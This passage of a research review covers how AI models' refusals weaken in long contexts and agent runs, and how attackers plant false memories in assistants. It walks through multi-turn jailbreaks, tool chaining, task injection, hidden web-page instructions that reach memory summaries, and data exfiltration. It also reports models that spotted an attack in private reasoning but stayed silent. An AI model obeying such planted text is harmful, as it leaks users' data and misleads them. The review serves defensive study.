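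The refusal signal can weaken without any added text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested a method that compresses a prompt into a shorter internal form. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the signal for compressed harmful prompts fell to about the level of prompts the models don't refuse. The researchers had calibrated their measure of this signal on uncompressed prompts, so it may be less reliable on compressed ones.

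A single direction is also an incomplete measure of refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used a small model's activations to predict whether it would refuse or comply. The best single direction scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a method that used all the activations scored 0.85. The sample was only 70 cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if adding or removing a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction is relevant, but the model may not normally use it to refuse.

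Reasoning can also strengthen refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether some models refused.

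The reasoning in these two studies was presumably about the harmful request, while in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it was about an unrelated puzzle. What the reasoning is about may therefore matter more than how long it is. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a model refuses when given reasoning about the request and when given equally long reasoning about a puzzle.

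## Agents with long histories, late 2025–2026

Researchers added the extra text on purpose in the flooding experiments, but an agent adds it during ordinary work. Each page it opens, file it reads or log it prints stays in the context for later steps unless the software removes or summarises it.

Text builds up quickly in an agent's context. About 58 files of the size in Anthropic's simulated Claude Code session would come to 100,000 tokens. Some jobs now run for more than a day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one in which the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that software can check. A job that long could fill a context window many times over. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes how stored notes can also build up across separate tasks.

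A long history might weaken an agent's refusals, as padding did in some chat models. It might also just give the agent more chances to do something harmful, or give an attacker more chances to steer it. Most studies of agents can't separate these effects. *When Refusals Fail*, from December 2025, comes closest to measuring the effect of length alone.

### Padded agent tasks

The researchers started from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents. One task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The agent uses simulated tools, so its actions have no effect outside the test. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks, which show whether the agent can still do the work. Mia and colleagues point out that AgentHarm is only in English and leaves out multi-turn attacks.

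The public test set has 44 harmful tasks, each in four versions. The researchers used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would come from the padding, not poor planning. They scored each run from 0 to 1 with a rubric that gives credit for partly finished tasks. A language model separately judged whether the agent had refused.

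They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles and textbooks related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. The table shows the results for random tokens added after the task.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
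|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no longer tests |

The paper gives two figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens, both well below the original 80%. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section describes the rate as half the original, which would be about 40%.

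### Fewer refusals without more harm

Grok is an extreme case of the two measures of success diverging. At 200,000 tokens it refused less often but could hardly complete anything. Its score on harmless tasks collapsed, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks dropped over the same range. The falling refusal rate looks like a serious safety failure only when it is read without these scores.

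GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the padding grew, but this explains only part of the drop in its score on harmful tasks, which fell to about a third of the original. Refusals rose from 5% to 40%, so the share of tasks the model attempted fell from 95% to 60%. That alone would leave the score at about 63% of the original. The model's ability also halved, judging by the harmless tasks. Together, the two effects would leave 0.63 × 0.5, or about 32%, which is close to the observed result. This estimate is rough because a run that ends in a refusal can still earn partial credit.

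The researchers doubt that safety training caused all of the extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task may decline to continue, and a judge could count this as a refusal. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse, and about equally badly on harmful and harmless tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most worrying of the four models, although its scores changed the least. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it scored somewhat higher on harmful tasks, refused slightly less often, and could still do harmless tasks, as one would expect if padding weakened refusals without reducing ability. The effect was small and disappeared near the model's length limit, where it refused much more often.

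GPT-5's steady refusals are encouraging but hard to compare with other models' results. The usual judge missed cases in which GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative, so the researchers used a stronger judge and stricter instructions for this model. They also tested it only up to 150,000 tokens because it could not handle 200,000. They tried harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 could still have done the harmful tasks it refused at greater lengths.

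The paper also divides the results into eight types of harm and reports that refusals changed at different lengths for different types. With 44 tasks, each type has only five or six, so these differences could easily come from a few unusual tasks. The researchers ran everything at least three times, but repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this problem.

### What the padding was and where it stood

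GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks clearly depended on the kind of padding. It scored highest with fiction, then with related articles, then with random tokens. It scored lowest with descriptions of other tasks, even though the prompt told it which one to complete. Similarly, in the tests with mathematics problems, models often answered a neighbouring question. Grok refused too often to show a similar pattern across padding types.

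The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Shah and colleagues had found that chat models gave the most harmful answers when a long text followed the request, the arrangement that hurt the agents' performance more. Both results can be true because an agent has to keep returning to its instructions through a series of tool calls, while a chat model needs to write only one answer.

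Real agents usually get their task first and collect other text afterwards, so the tests with padding after the task seem more realistic. But that padding arrived in a single block before the agent had done anything, and it contained no code, tool output or record of the agent's earlier actions. Short multi-turn attacks seem to work largely because of what the model has already written, so a real history might affect refusals in ways this experiment could not detect.

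### Refusing after the first step

Some agents in *When Refusals Fail* began a harmful task before refusing to continue. The researchers call a refusal delayed if it comes after at least one tool call. An agent might run the searches for a disinformation campaign and then refuse to publish the result, perhaps because only the post looks harmful by itself.

A late refusal may not prevent the harm. If the task is to steal data, an agent that refuses the last step might already have copied the files. But an agent that stops just before publishing something false has prevented most of the damage. Researchers would therefore need to look at which steps the agent completed.

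Only a small share of the refusals were delayed. The share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast, and the researchers suggest that a long context may keep models from recognising harm at the outset. But Grok also refused less often overall with longer contexts, which could raise the delayed share by itself. If it refused 35 tasks with a short context and 17 with a long one, and three refusals were delayed in each case, the delayed share would double from 9% to 18%. The researchers' explanation would need evidence that the number of delayed refusals rose, or that some tasks moved from an early refusal to a delayed one.

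### More steps, more chances

A harmful result can come from several steps combined rather than from a single step that an agent could refuse. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer emails and comes across personal details, which it arguably needs for context. A safety system that checks each action separately would probably approve all of them, even if together they lead to a violation.

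The researchers modelled agents' behaviour as an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states with fixed probabilities and at least one state is impossible to leave. All the agents in their experiments eventually reached a safety violation when nobody supervised them. If a violation is the only state the agent can't leave, and it can always get there, a violation is certain sooner or later, however small the risk at each step. How soon a violation happens is therefore more informative than whether it happens. The researchers also found that only some types of task had a sharp point after which a violation became very hard to avoid.

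Long jobs are riskier even when an agent's safety behaviour doesn't change, because each step is another chance for a violation, just as each repeated attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. With a hypothetical 0.5% chance of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one is about 5% after 10 steps, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. To show that length weakens safety, a study would therefore have to find that the risk per step rises as the run goes on, not just that longer runs contain more violations.

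*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents in 180 scenarios, first with at most four exchanges with an attacker and then with at most ten. The share of unsafe runs rose most in a category called long-horizon instability, from 62.9% to 80.0%. If the risk per exchange were constant, 62.9% after four exchanges would imply about 92% after ten. The observed rise was smaller, so it could have happened without agents becoming less safe as the conversation went on. But the scenarios probably differed in difficulty, which would also make the rise smaller, so agents may still have become less safe. In either case, a test limited to four exchanges would have missed some failures.

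There is some evidence that agents can stop following the rules they were given. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long contexts agents become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following rules that require an action. For instance, an agent might keep signing its emails as instructed but write to customers despite a rule against it. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can remove safety rules from an agent's history without any sign that they are gone, a danger that comes from shortening the context rather than from its length.

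### AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of agents under long attacks. The benchmark has 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as online shops and office software, and covers five types of attack. A planning model devises each attack, a second model with its refusals removed carries it out and adjusts it to the agent's behaviour, and a third decides whether it has succeeded.

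- In intent hijacking, a user talks the agent into a harmful task over up to seven turns.
- In tool chaining, a user splits the task into tool calls that look harmless, over up to 20 turns.
- In objective drifting, text in web pages or other material gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand.
- In task injection, outside material gets the agent to do a harmful task alongside the user's own.
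- In memory poisoning, the false entries arrive through outside material, such as emails or code comments.

The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Average | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.5% | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
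| Llama 3.1 | 66.5% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.2% | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7% | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 38.8% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but the model's five results average 60.2%, which is the figure in the table. The other five averages match the results in their rows.

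Tool chaining worked on every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but carried out nearly three quarters of the chained tasks. Jiang and colleagues say this is because no single call is obviously harmful, the same problem that *SafetyDrift* describes. An agent would have to work out the combined effect of the calls in order to refuse.

The intent hijacking attack is based on X-Teaming, which succeeded on only 3.1% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a chatbot in *MT-JailBench*. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, intent hijacking succeeded 27.2% of the time. It may be easier to persuade a model to use a tool than to write something harmful, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and judges. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused, but weaker models might have carried out some of them without any attack.

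To test whether long attacks work better than short ones, the researchers compared task injection with a single planted message telling the agent to prioritize the harmful task. Task injection raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 50.7% to 86.8% for Llama 3.1, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under both attacks. The single message was fixed and openly harmful, whereas the longer attack was adapted to the agent and its purpose was disguised. Either difference could account for some of the gain.

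Attack success also rose with the maximum number of turns in tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, and it rose more steeply than when the attacker got extra attempts to refine its text. This is evidence that additional turns help an attacker, but only weak evidence about the effect of context length, because each turn adds a planted message as well as more tokens, and no attack lasted more than 20 turns.

Repeating the user's request at every round, one of the defences in the study, cut objective drifting from 73.7% to 31.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 79.2% to 51.7% for GPT-4o. Long attacks may therefore work because the original task loses influence as more text follows it. Repetition barely affected task injection on GPT-5.1, where the rate went from 21.5% to 20.8%, and on Qwen-3 the rate rose slightly. In that attack the agent still does what the user asked, so a reminder of the request does little to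 stop it from doing the extra task as well.

### Developers' own tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether long conversations can draw out harmful behaviour, and it publishes the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic says these multi-turn tests measure how well a model handles gradual escalation, reworded requests and changes of context. In 2026 the results varied from model to model, with no steady improvement.

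| Model | Date of card | Multi-turn result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Similar overall to Sonnet 4.6, but raised concerns about a request's purpose earlier |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | In line with Opus 4.8, with some replies longer and more detailed than desirable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | About as good as Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |

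Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the change most relevant to gradual attacks, which is that the model asks about the purpose of a request early, before it has written much that an attacker can build on. For Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own chat service's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests. Companies that use the model through the API don't get those instructions automatically.

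Results for agents can differ from results for conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests, which covered programming and computer use. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work and with tasks that have both legitimate and malicious uses. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in the finished product.

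These tests cover long exchanges, but they don't show how safety changes as the context grows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, lists only ProgramBench in its long-context section, which is among the capability tests. OpenAI's figures for long conversations, from October 2025 and May 2026, are about users in distress, and the company didn't break them down by length.

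*When Refusals Fail* measured refusals by context length but did not test any Claude or Gemini models. AgentLAB tested one Claude model and one Gemini model, but varied the number of turns instead of context length. Both studies used models released before 2026, so neither covers Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, or the models OpenAI and Google released in 2026.

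## False memories that outlast a session, 2024 to May 2026

The attacks on agents in the last section mostly end when the session does. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024, according to Learn Prompting, and text from one conversation could then affect later ones. Within months, a security researcher showed that text the user had not written could also enter this memory and affect later conversations. By early 2026, businesses were trying the method on real users, and in May 2026 a large experiment measured how often each step worked.

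### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside material could write false entries into ChatGPT's memory. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, reports that this worked with a Google document linked to the chat and with an uploaded image. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from web pages, and the workarounds Rehberger found were unreliable. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* describes one demonstration in which ChatGPT stored that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

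Rehberger could add dozens of entries at once or delete all the existing ones. ChatGPT displayed a notice that its memory had changed, and the user could click it to see the new entries. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because the attack let a stranger alter a user's stored data.

A month later he reported a more serious version in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted entry was an instruction to send the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, in every new conversation. The attack relied on a weakness in how ChatGPT displayed images, which OpenAI had fixed in the web version in December 2023 but not in its other apps. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. This stopped planted entries from sending data that way, but websites and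 documents could still write false memories.

ChatGPT later passed web pages to a separate model that had no access to the user's memories, presumably to limit such attacks. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports a way around this separation, because the main model still received the separate model's output. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the advisory. According to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*, Rehberger also planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini, even though Google limited what Gemini's tools could do while it processed outside material.

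All of these were demonstrations by researchers. They established that the attacks were possible on real products, but not how often they would work.

### A planted summary

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack on an agent. The team used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents, to build a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

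In the demonstration, the victim asked the assistant to read a web page the attacker had prepared. The page's hidden instructions targeted the later summary, so nothing odd appeared in the conversation. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and silently sent the details to the attacker.

In the first session, the hostile text was part of a web page. The summary moved it into the second session's system instructions, which carry more authority.

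Unit 42 had left Amazon's protective filters off. Amazon responded that its filter for prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in safeguards can stop this attack. Unit 42 gave one worked example and no success rate.

### Recommendations planted by businesses

The clearest evidence of attempts on real users involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind a button that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included marketing copy.

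All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Free software for making such buttons had helped the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts, and its report doesn't give the number of assistants that saved an entry or show that any later recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier reports of such behaviour in its own Copilot. The sample consisted of links in emails, so it is a poor guide to how common the buttons are on the web.

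These prompts reach the assistant as the user's own message, so an assistant that ignores every instruction in a document could still obey them, unless it asks before saving anything. Refusal training is also unlikely to help, since recommending a brand doesn't break any rule about dangerous content. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) compared the practice to search-engine optimisation and predicted that it would become big business.

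### Three rates

AgentLAB reported only one success rate per model for memory poisoning, so its results don't show at which step the unsuccessful attacks failed. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. In their attack, a user asks an assistant about a document that an attacker has tampered with, and the assistant stores a false fact about the user. The attacker has no access to the model, the memory or any later conversation.

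The researchers defined three rates:

- The write rate is the share of cases in which the assistant's memory ends up with an entry that has the meaning the attacker intended.
- The retrieval rate is the share of planted entries that the system brings into a later session.
- The use rate is the share of later sessions in which the entry affects what the assistant writes or does, counting only sessions that have the entry in their context.

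Multiplying the three rates gives the attack's exact end-to-end success rate only if each rate was measured on cases that passed the previous step. The researchers mostly tested the steps on separate samples, because a model that rarely saved false entries would otherwise have left too few entries for the later tests.

The write tests used 700 cases with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, computer code and tweets. Each case paired a document with a false memory and a question that a user might ask about the document. In the 500 behaviour cases, the false memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, such as a liking for Pepsi over Coca-Cola or a large credit card debt. In the 200 agent-action cases, it was a supposed working habit that would lead an agent to do harm, such as sending backups to an outside address.

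The researchers cut documents to 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens, so the results show the effect of planted context without flooding.

They tested six models with two memory designs. In the first, the assistant decides what to save, as in ChatGPT and Claude. In the second, a separate model called a memory manager reads the exchange afterwards and extracts facts from it. The researchers' manager, based on the popular memory system Mem0, received the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document.

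### What the assistants saved

The table gives the write rates without any added defence.

| Model | Behaviour, assistant saves | Behaviour, separate manager | Agent action, assistant saves | Agent action, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
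| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most of the false preferences and beliefs but very few of the harmful working habits. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to obviously dangerous instructions than to statements that look like ordinary preferences.

For comparison, the researchers tried a simpler attack from earlier work. When the assistant was in charge of saving memories, this attack succeeded in under 5% of behaviour cases on the two GPT models and never on Claude, but in 62% to 79% on the other three models. Testing only this attack would have made GPT-5.5 look nearly immune.

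Write rates were lower with a separate manager, because the false claim first had to appear in the assistant's reply. Hiding the document from the manager didn't solve the problem, much as hiding memories from ChatGPT's browsing model had not. (The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek a rate of 82.2% for behaviour cases when the assistant saves, which would make it an exception, but the main results have 96.2%.)

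The choice of manager also mattered. The researchers replayed 70 cases for each assistant with five managers. Averaged over the six assistants, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiments used Flash-Lite, so many real systems with separate managers may do better than the table suggests.

The researchers conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but this is true only if Claude is excluded from the assistants. Averaged over the five managers, the rate was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 29% and 57% for the other assistants.

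A write rate also depends on the software around the model. The researchers imitated how each company presents documents and memories, working partly from leaked system prompts. In their imitation of ChatGPT, a document arrived as unlabeled plain text, while their imitation of Claude wrapped it in tags and included a warning that stored memories might be malicious. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false entries in the Claude or Gemini setup than in its own. Claude still resisted most agent-action entries in more permissive setups, so its training probably explains part of its resistance.

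The models also differed in how often they warned the user. When Claude saved nothing, its reply openly mentioned a suspicious instruction in the document in 42% of the behaviour cases and 61% of the agent-action cases. For the GPT models, the rate was at most about 3%. In some defended tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi identified the attack in their private reasoning but gave an ordinary answer. The user then had no reason to avoid the document and might later open it in a less resistant assistant.

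The researchers repeated 25 successful attacks by hand on each of three live websites. ChatGPT saved the false entry in 24 cases, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. The attack therefore works outside the laboratory setup, but these results don't show how often, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked.

### Related and unrelated requests

For the later steps, the researchers placed false entries among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. They tested 200 behaviour entries in conversations of three to six turns, and 200 agent-action entries in simulated workspaces built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false entry, and the rest were unrelated.

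The researchers asked each model directly to save these entries. When a model refused, they used another model's version. Claude saved only 56.5% of the agent-action entries, so some of its later results are for entries it would not have written.

In the main retrieval test, a small model chose which entries were relevant to the new request. It retrieved 90% to 98% of the false entries for related requests and 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. The table shows how often false entries were used once they were in the context.

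| Model | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Agent action, related | Agent action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

Relevance therefore limits the attack twice, first when the system selects memories and again when the model decides what to do with them. (The paper's introduction describes the 60% to 89% for related agent actions as retrieval rates, but they are use rates.)

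Not every memory system applies the first limit. The researchers also tested a search that always returns the entries closest in meaning to the request, even if none are relevant. When set to return five results from a store of 40 to 60 memories, it returned 98% to 99% of the agent-action entries for unrelated requests, but only 3% to 6% of the behaviour entries. In products that load every memory into each session, only the model's judgement keeps an irrelevant entry from having an effect.

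That judgement works poorly for related requests because a false entry then looks like useful background. If the memory says that the user has a health condition, a careful assistant should plan meals around it. The model can follow the false entry and still appear to do what the user asked. To refuse, it would have to treat stored information about the user as suspect, and the context gives little reason to do so.

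Models saved entries that leak data less often than entries that sabotage work or take over systems, yet every agent acted on data-leaking entries more often than on any other type. Gemini did so in 67% of its runs and Claude in 44%. The same explanation may apply here, since an upload may look suspicious in a stranger's document but routine as the last step of a user's usual workflow.

A language model judged whether an entry had affected the outcome. For agent runs, it judged whether the agent had attempted the harmful action, and it matched human labels on 97.5% of them. Agreement was weaker for conversations, where an entry's influence can be slight, though most of the influence was more than slight. DeepSeek showed some influence in 45.5% of all its conversations and strong influence in 38%.

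### From document to harm

The researchers also tested the full attack, from the tampered document to the later session, using the small model for retrieval. For related requests, the end-to-end success rate ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across models for behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions. For unrelated requests, it was at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for agent actions.

Multiplying each model's separate published rates shows roughly where its protection comes from. The last column of the table gives this product for related requests, with the assistant in charge of saving.

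| Model and type of entry | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, behaviour | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaviour | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, agent action | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent action | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

False memories affect the behaviour of GPT-5.4 and Claude almost equally. GPT-5.4 saves nearly everything but often disregards the entry later, while Claude saves less but relies more on what it saves. Comparing only how often they save entries would make Claude look much safer.

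For agent actions, Claude's low result comes almost entirely from the write step. If an attacker got past that step, Claude would still act on the entry in 60% of related tasks where the system retrieved it.

The products are only approximate. GPT-5.4's 79% for agent actions is higher than any end-to-end rate in the paper. One possible reason is that the entries agents acted on most often, those that leak data, were among the hardest to get saved.

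These rates also apply only to users who have already opened a tampered document and later ask about a related subject. The chance that a random user suffers harm would be far lower, and would depend on how many such documents are in circulation. However, the study used only one tampered document per session, and an attacker who could get the same user to open several might succeed more often.

### Instructions and labels as defences

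Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change the prompt, all with the assistant in charge of saving:

- A plain instruction in the system prompt told the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- An optimised instruction did the same, after an automatic method had repeatedly revised it against attacks.
- Labelling marked the document as untrusted and added a reminder not to save anything from it.
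- The combined defence used the plain instruction and the labels together.

The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, developed with each defence in place. Each cell in the table shows the write rates for behaviour cases, first under the original attack and then under the adaptive one.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
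| Plain instruction | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Optimised instruction | 0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Labelling | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
| Combined | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

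The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on the GPT models. The optimised version stopped nearly all attacks before the adaptive attack, which raised Kimi's rate from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's to 25.2% (21.8% according to the paper's text). Rates for agent actions followed a similar pattern but were generally lower, with Kimi's rising from 2.5% to 37.5% under the optimised instruction.

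No single defence worked for all six models, but for every model except DeepSeek, at least one of the four defences kept the write rate below 4% under both attacks. A developer could therefore gain a good deal by testing several defences on its own model, since one that worked on another model might do almost nothing.

The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the original, as with Claude under the plain instruction. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher figure in each cell is more realistic. A more persistent attacker might exceed both figures.

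Under both kinds of instruction, the models could still save memories when users directly asked them to, which rules out one form of over-refusal. But users may also want an assistant to remember something from a document, such as the deadline in a contract, and a rule against saving anything from documents would interfere with that.

The study did not systematically test safeguards for entries already saved, such as letting users review, correct or delete them, or recording each entry's source. Such measures might also have limited the false memories in Rehberger's demonstrations, since users who followed ChatGPT's notice could find and remove the entries.

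### Detecting hostile text

In another approach, the researchers had language models scan documents for hostile passages and remove them before the assistant read the documents. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the passages.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish tampered documents from clean ones. This required access to the models' internals, so they used a separate group of six models. The best single-layer probe scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. This score is the chance that a probe rates a random tampered document as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. As few as 125 training documents were enough for a score above 0.95.

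Scores like these can still mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, a probe that catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 500 clean documents for every hostile one. That might be acceptable if a flag only makes the assistant ask before saving, but not if it blocks the document.

A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another when the researchers used a simple method to match the two models' activations. A better matching method raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target model. The attack apparently leaves a partly similar trace in different models.

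The researchers also measured how much attention the hostile passage received. In every model the attack worked on, the passage received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, about 1.6 times as much in Gemma-4-26B. In flooding, by contrast, the danger is that a harmful request receives too little attention.

However, attention to the hostile passages was not enough for the attack to succeed. GPT-OSS-20B also attended noticeably to them but saved none of the false entries in a limited test. The model also has to treat the passage as an instruction. The measurements are correlational, so the extra attention could be a result of the model starting to comply.

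## How memory systems keep, spread or lose a planted instruction, June–November 2026

*Hidden in Memory* compared assistants that save their own memories with assistants that leave this to a separate manager. Memory systems also differ in how much of a session they keep, whether they rewrite old entries and what they later return to the context. Several 2026 studies tested how these differences affect a planted entry. Some designs rarely retrieved the entry, while others copied it into new entries.

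### Five memory designs

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with five open-source memory systems. Each system saves material when a session ends and adds some of it to the context when the next one starts.

| System | What it stores | What it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | One note per session, linked to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
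| Mem0 | Short facts that a model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Graphiti | The full session, plus a graph of people, things and their relations | Up to 10 relations from the graph |
| Letta | A small core memory, past conversations and an archive | All of the core memory, plus up to 5 results from each of two searches |
| Memora | Short facts, linked to the full sessions they came from | About 10 facts, plus linked sessions |

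A-MEM's notes can keep much of a session's text, so a planted instruction usually stays recognisable. A-MEM also revises older notes when it adds related ones, which can spread the instruction to clean notes. Mem0's extraction step may drop the instruction or reduce it to a vaguer fact.

Graphiti keeps the full text but doesn't return it. In one inspected banking run, the stored session contained the instruction word for word, but the relations Graphiti returned left it out. Memora, by contrast, can return hostile text that its search did not match, because the search may find a harmless fact and follow its link to the original session. With Letta, much depends on whether the instruction gets into the core memory, which the agent sees in every session whatever the request.

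### One poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, which are sequences of ordinary agent tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one of four fields: office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix the four fields, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless chats. Each task starts a new session, and its context contains only the user's request and whatever the memory system returns.

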